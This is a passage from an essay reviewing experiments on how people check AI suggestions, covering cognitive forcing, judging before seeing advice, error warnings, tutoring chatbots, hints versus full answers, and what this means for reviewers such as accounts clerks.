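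The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether a click, a wait or a first answer works best. Showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference. The confidence message was a flag beside a full answer, much like the traffic light.

People can also reject a wrong suggestion without finding the right answer. When the AI was wrong, people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement only 3% of the time with immediate suggestions, 9% with forcing and 18% without AI. In both groups with AI, about two-thirds of the answers were mistakes people made themselves rather than copied from the AI. The best replacement was hard to find, and delaying a suggestion or casting doubt on it doesn't show people what it is.

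Buçinca and colleagues then split people by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole task from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but the rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained significantly and by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so it is less certain that forcing benefits the groups unequally than that it helps overall.

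People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide to which design helps people catch errors. A 30-second wait could also nearly double the time a decision takes, since the whole study took 15 minutes on average for 26 questions, or less than 35 seconds each.

### Judging before seeing the advice

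Asking people for their own answer first is perhaps the most natural kind of forcing, and it may have protected the technologists in the blood bank. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens to that first answer once the advice appears. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. About half gave their own judgement and then saw an AI's assessment, which they could confirm or change. The rest saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

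On the third case, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But when the people who had judged first went on to confirm or change the AI's assessment, only 43.2% ended up with the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% at the same step among people who saw the assessment first.

Only 25 of 150 people accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright. By subtraction, 67 chose "medium", which neither the statements nor the AI suggested. They seem to have compromised between the evidence and the advice. Their answers don't count as following the AI, but they were still wrong.

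In a second experiment, with nine clearer cases and 260 people, those who had already seen wrong advice again made worse judgements, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale of guilt. Again, judging first gave no lasting protection. When people confirmed or changed the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who had already judged for themselves were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who had not. Seeing correct advice first helped in the first experiment but made no significant difference in this one.

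The experts who used EduPanel also rated first, but they mostly kept their ratings. They may have been surer of their subject. They were also revising their own ratings, while people using the courtroom screen had to confirm or change the AI's. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide, using AI for a second opinion, and having someone else examine the disagreements.

For physicians, the order of advice and judgment may matter less than these results suggest. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and others in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. That comparison doesn't separate correct advice from incorrect advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested both orders with 48 physicians while the AI's advice gradually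 got worse. Only three of the 24 physicians in each group mentioned the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked about changes, 41.7% of those who saw the advice first and 33.3% of those who judged first said they had noticed the decline. Physicians who judged first also became less confident in their unaided diagnoses, although those diagnoses had not become less accurate.

### Telling people that medical AI can err

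The simplest flag is a general warning at the start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants, who were students or people recruited online, decided whether pictures of tissue showed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was always wrong about one kind of picture, which made up ten of the 60. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

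The table shows the share of errors on the kind of picture the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
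| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments look encouraging. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first that designers should state the error rate instead of the accuracy. But the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly, so the wording may not matter much. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice, but it may have helped once the AI was off. People who had not seen the warning then made significantly more errors than those who had never had AI advice, while people who had seen it did not. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other.

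In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed errors in its suggestions, whether or not they had been warned. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. Yet they followed many wrong suggestions on pictures that people without AI nearly always classified correctly. The warning that the AI sometimes errs covered something most would have noticed anyway, and it didn't identify which suggestions to distrust.

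The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on pictures where the AI was right, so they do not seem to have made people reject good advice. This is only weak reassurance, because most of those pictures were easy enough to classify without advice. A doctor who becomes generally suspicious of the AI risks more errors on hard cases. Doctors may also be no better at resisting wrong suggestions. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), physicians decided whether to give patients a fictitious treatment after an AI had wrongly classified the patients as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians trusted the classifications and did not use the available information to override them.

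### Delaying only the doubtful answers

Once an answer is on the screen, a flag mainly helps people see which answers to recheck. It doesn't make them forget a wrong answer or give them a better one. A delay before every answer can't show which ones need rechecking. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, and a flag could identify those cases.

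Suppose a clinic gets 200 AI suggestions a day, of which 180 are right. A 30-second wait before each one adds up to 100 minutes a day. If people respond as they did in the meal experiment, the waits lead to about 4 more correct decisions where the AI is wrong (19% of 20) and 9 fewer where it is right (5% of 180), a net loss of about 5 correct decisions a day.

Suppose a flag marks 14 of the 20 wrong suggestions and 18 of the 180 right ones, and the software imposes the wait only on those 32. The waits take 16 minutes in total. Doctors make between two and three more correct decisions where the AI is wrong and about one fewer where it is right, a small net gain. The six wrong suggestions without a flag get no wait, and doctors who rely on the flag may check them less carefully than before.

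## Tutoring and memory: what hints and answers leave behind

An aid can also affect how well people later catch errors without it. Reviewers need that skill when the aid misses an error or is down. Education researchers have studied this effect much more than automation researchers.

### Two chatbots in a maths class

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives most of the details.

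In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes had only notes and textbooks during practice. Others had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that usually gave the solution when asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same model told to give hints and never the full solution.

One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor was instructed to ask pupils who hadn't started what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn pupils who thought the slope was 2 that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

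The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average grade of the classes without one.

| Grade out of 100 | No chatbot | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without any help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam grades by 17%, or about 5 points out of 100. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127%, or 36 points, and left exam grades about level with those of the classes without a chatbot. The hints therefore prevented the drop in exam grades but led to no measurable gain.

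Pupils misjudged how both tools had affected their learning. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

### Wrong answers or too little practice

The chatbots also differed in accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and miscalculated in 8%. GPT Tutor's instructions contained correct solutions written by teachers, along with common mistakes and how to respond to them. The experiment therefore compared hints based on correct solutions with answers that were often wrong.

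Accuracy seems to explain the whole difference in practice grades between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. Bastani and colleagues estimated how each chatbot's effect varied with GPT Base's error rate on each problem. For problems that GPT Base always got right, their estimates imply a gain of about 36 points with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor.

GPT Base's errors explain the smaller part of the loss in the exam. On problems where it always solved the matching practice problem correctly, the estimated loss is still 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total. That estimate is not statistically significant, so the experiment leaves some doubt about whether a chatbot that was always right would also have lowered exam scores.

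The researchers think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". If pupils had learned its wrong methods, they should have got lower grades on the matching exam problems, but the wrong methods had no significant effect on those grades. Its miscalculations lowered practice grades about as much as its wrong methods did, although the pupils knew enough arithmetic to catch the miscalculations. Many pupils apparently copied the answers without checking them, which is the commission error that reviewers of automated outputs also make.

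*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that even correct answers can do harm. In two of its three experiments, adults solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solution to each problem, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?" After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning and participants solved three more alone. A comparison group never had AI. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

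| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / never had AI | Skipped: after AI help / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 1 | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions 2 | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All these differences are significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. The AI helped weak participants pass that filter, so the filter and an attention check together removed 43 people from the comparison group but only six from the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test given before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

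There was no penalty for wrong answers, and participants' pay did not depend on their score, so the researchers interpret skipping as a lack of persistence. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower, and that people who always get help don't find out what they can do alone. The researchers tested participants immediately after removing the AI, so the effect could be gone an hour later. People at work also usually have more reason to keep trying than these participants did.

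### People who asked for hints

Of the 308 participants who had the AI in the second fractions experiment, 61% said they mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they did not use it. Those who asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarifications and 89% for those who did not use the AI. The comparison group solved 77%. People who asked for answers also skipped more problems than those who asked for hints (13% against 5%).

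The participants chose how to use the AI, which weakens this evidence for hints. People who ignored the AI did 12 points better than the comparison group, even though neither group had any help from it. That gap must come mostly from differences between the people or from chance, and it is as large as the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers. The groups did not differ significantly on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may not show cause and effect.

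Other studies differ on whether AI help reduces later skill. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students with earlier access to AI help scored higher on homework in a mathematical proofs course, but did not differ significantly from other students in a later exam without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and learning in maths, though the study had no random assignment.

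*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, among 274 participants, those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. AI help can evidently teach people, so the harm in the other experiments probably depends on how people use it.

### Remembering an answer and working it out

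Averages across many studies of feedback may not show that hints work better than full answers, because they group hints with other elaborated feedback, which can include the answer. In the 2015 meta-analysis of 40 studies by Van der Kleij and others, the average effect on learning was 0.49 standard deviations for elaborated feedback, 0.32 for the correct response and 0.05 for a bare "right" or "wrong". Van den Broek, Segers and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Elaborate Feedback During Practice Tests*, counted only five studies in the meta-analysis that used hints to prompt learners to try again.

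Memory experiments compare hints with answers more directly. In 2010, Finn and Metcalfe showed people who could not answer general knowledge questions either more and more letters of the answer until they could complete it, or the full answer to copy out. According to van den Broek and colleagues, those who worked it out from the letters remembered it better. But Kornell and others later found that people remembered word pairs about equally well whether they completed a partly hidden word or copied the whole one.

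The disagreement may have arisen because Finn and Metcalfe did not limit study time, so people with hints probably spent longer on each answer. Some people may also never have known the answers, in which case the letters helped them learn something new rather than recall it.

Van den Broek and colleagues ran three classroom experiments on foreign vocabulary in which each student practised for 15 minutes with each kind of feedback, to control for time. After a mistake, the software either showed the correct translation or gave a hint and let the student try again. If the second attempt also failed, it showed the translation. The table gives the average number of words students recalled in a later session.

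| Hint | Students | Words recalled after seeing answers | Words recalled after hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last letters | 85 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Memory aid, such as "Zorro" for "sorrow" | 90 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Similar word in another language | 74 | 12.8 | 11.2 |

None of these differences is significant. With letter hints, students spent longer on each mistake and practised fewer words, 16.5 on average instead of 19.3.

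The memory aids helped during practice. After a mistake, students got the word right the next time in 64% of cases, compared with 50% when the software had shown the answer instead. Students later recalled significantly more words only when the test also showed the memory aids. On that test, they recalled 9.9 of the words they had practised with the aids and 7.5 of the others. A hint may therefore improve performance only while it is available, which is enough if a clerk's software always displays it.

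Giving people the full answer can also help them remember much more. In *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues had 258 people learn Luganda words. Supplying the correct answer after a mistake increased what people remembered a week later by 494%. A clerk who often sees the right supplier code might learn it the same way.

Hints seem more useful for learning a method than for memorising facts. Schwerter and colleagues cite a review in which Clariana and Koul found that letting learners try again worked better than other feedback for deeper understanding but worse for memorisation. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Attali in which people solving mathematical problems learned more when they could try again than when they saw the correct answer at once, and adding hints helped further.

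Schwerter and colleagues found a similar benefit in a university statistics course with 87 students. In alternating weeks, students received hints after a first wrong answer. The hints improved their work during the session and their results on a test question a week later. Students eventually saw the solution every week, so the experiment shows that hints can help when combined with the answer, but it did not test hints alone.

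### When a learner knows too little

A hint leaves out part of the answer, which the learner has to supply from what they already know. GPT Tutor's question about parallel lines helps a pupil who has briefly forgotten that parallel lines have equal slopes, but a pupil who never learned this can't answer it. In the vocabulary experiments, students found the right translation from its first and last letters only 45% of the time, although they had seen every word and its translation earlier in the session.

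The programmers in the experiment by Tao and colleagues had the same problem. None of them fixed the hardest bug when they had only the name of the faulty method. A hint can also fail because someone doesn't understand the relevant rules. An accounts clerk who doesn't know whether a price should include tax can look at the right number on the invoice and still enter the wrong one.

*Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, a study of biology lessons, recommends that beginners start with worked examples, which show a complete solution, before moving to prompts that reveal it in steps. It also advises against leaving the use of such help entirely to learners at first, because many struggle to judge how well they are learning.

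Van den Broek's vocabulary software dealt with this problem by showing the answer when a hint failed, which it could detect by comparing each attempt with a known translation. An aid for reviewers could do the same, but it would also need to detect when a hint had failed. An invoice checker has only its own estimate of the price, so when a clerk enters a different price, it can't determine whether the hint failed or the estimate was wrong.

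### Telling people their own error pattern

Feedback can also cover a person's past errors instead of the current one. Balla, Setzer and Schulz (2023), in *Feeding-Back Error Patterns to Stimulate Self-Reflection versus Automated Debiasing of Judgments*, compared such feedback with software that corrects people's estimates automatically. If a manager's sales forecasts are usually 20% too high, for example, the software can reduce every new forecast accordingly, but this makes accurate forecasts worse. Their pilot experiment suggested that people given the feedback could make corrections more selectively than the software does.

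Balla and Setzer, in *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, followed this up with 97 students who estimated countries' populations, river lengths and mountain heights. After 15 questions, about half saw their average percentage error and the correct answers, while the rest took a break. Everyone then answered 15 new questions. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if software had corrected the second set of estimates from the students without feedback.

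Suppose a student guesses populations 90% too high but gets rivers and mountains exactly right. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the average error is 30%, so the software divides every new estimate by 1.3. If the student makes the same errors again, the populations are only 46% too high, but the rivers and mountains are 23% too low. The average size of the errors rises from 30% to 31%. A student who sees the list of past answers can notice that only the populations need adjusting.

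The table shows the share of students whose estimates were more accurate in the second set than in the first.

| Treatment of the second set | Share who improved |
|---|---|
| Student received feedback | 64.7% |
| No feedback or correction | 52.2% |
| Same automatic correction for all questions | 26.1% |
| Separate automatic correction for each kind of question | 50.0% |

Feedback did significantly better than the uniform correction, but that correction was worse than doing nothing. The difference between feedback and no feedback was not significant. In a second experiment with 61 people and other kinds of questions, 75.0% improved with feedback, significantly more than the 44.8% without it and the 48.3% with uniform correction. Feedback probably helps, but the experiments don't show that it would beat a good automatic correction based on more than 15 past answers.

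Students who knew the direction of their error still didn't know how far to adjust. In the first experiment, 82.4% of those who received feedback shifted their average error in the right direction, but some overshot and became less accurate.

These students were correcting their own habits, but a reviewer could receive the same kind of feedback about software, such as a note that it often reads a 2 as a 5 on one supplier's invoices. The note would help the reviewer catch the next misread price even if the aid missed it. Balla and Setzer did not test this, and a reviewer who knows one typical error might overlook others.

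### Help after a first attempt

Delaying help until people have tried the task themselves might preserve the practice that full answers take away. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested this with 97 graduate students in a data science course. Students compared a wrong program with a correct one, looked for the mistakes, and wrote a hint for the wrong program's imagined author, a task closer to reviewing than most classroom exercises are.

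The students' task was to write a hint for a programmer. Roughly a third of them had no AI help. Others could open a hint written by GPT-4 whenever they liked. The rest wrote their own hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised theirs. GPT-4's hint was a full answer for the students because it attempted their whole task, but it was often incomplete or partly wrong.

| AI help | Student hints that found no mistake | Median time, first week | Median time, second week |
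|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| On demand | 25% | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| After a first attempt | 12.5% | 28 minutes | 13 minutes |

Students who tried first wrote significantly better final hints than students without AI, but not significantly better ones than students with AI on demand. Some of the advantage over students without AI may come from effort, because many of them seem to have written something quickly to get the marks.

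Students who made a first attempt still depended on the AI. In both groups with AI help, students usually missed the mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. For example, one program rounded its result to five decimal places although the instructions said not to round, and most students overlooked this when GPT-4 did. One student deleted a correct fix from their first version, possibly because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned it. Similarly, people in the courtroom experiment by Agudo and colleagues often abandoned a correct first judgement.

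The final test of the course, which included debugging, was meant to measure what students had learned. Average scores were 5.7 out of 10 without AI, 4.8 with AI on demand and 5.7 with delayed AI. The pattern fits the idea that delayed help protects learning, but the differences were not significant. The comparison included only 55 students, and the task was a small part of the course.

Delaying help also requires giving people enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay giving a decision and their reasons for it. Some had an AI chatbot from the start, while others had it only for the last third of the time or not at all. People who began alone wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but people who had the chatbot from the start did better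 when they had only ten.

People given 30 minutes also remembered less of the documents if they had the chatbot from the start. That matters for a reviewer who may later have to explain a decision or recognise a related error. Zhi and colleagues did not test people on a new task afterwards, so their experiment provides little evidence about lasting skill.

### From pupils to reviewers

Unlike pupils, reviewers correct a machine's errors, so they mainly need to learn where the software fails. Full answers may teach this quite well. A clerk who sees "$42, not $45" several times might start to check every 5 from that supplier, without having worked out any of the corrections.

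This works only if the answers are right, as they were in most of the tutoring and memory experiments. At work, a wrong suggested correction may go unnoticed, and the clerk can learn a false pattern from it.

A school can accept worse practice work if pupils learn more, but an accounts department has to weigh any loss of skill against the errors it fails to correct today. Suppose an aid gives the right correction for 900 of 1,000 errors and misses the other 100, of which clerks would normally catch half. If relying on the aid reduced their skill by 17%, the proportion lost in the Turkish exams, they would catch eight or nine fewer. Replacing the answers with hints to prevent this would leave more errors uncorrected overall if it reduced corrections of the other 900 by even 1%.

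The calculation changes if the missed errors are especially serious or the aid often breaks down. Without the aid, the same clerks would catch about 415 of the 1,000 errors instead of 500. The loss for professionals could be larger or smaller than 17%, because they already know their work, while the pupils were still learning the material. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study that points to a loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. None of the experiments above followed professional reviewers over months of work with hints or full answers.

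Separating practice from live work can avoid the trade-off. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they would keep their flying skills. An accounts department could show clerks full answers for live invoices and regularly have them check old invoices without the answers. The department already knows the errors in the old invoices, so it could measure whether the clerks' skill was declining, and a missed error would cost nothing.
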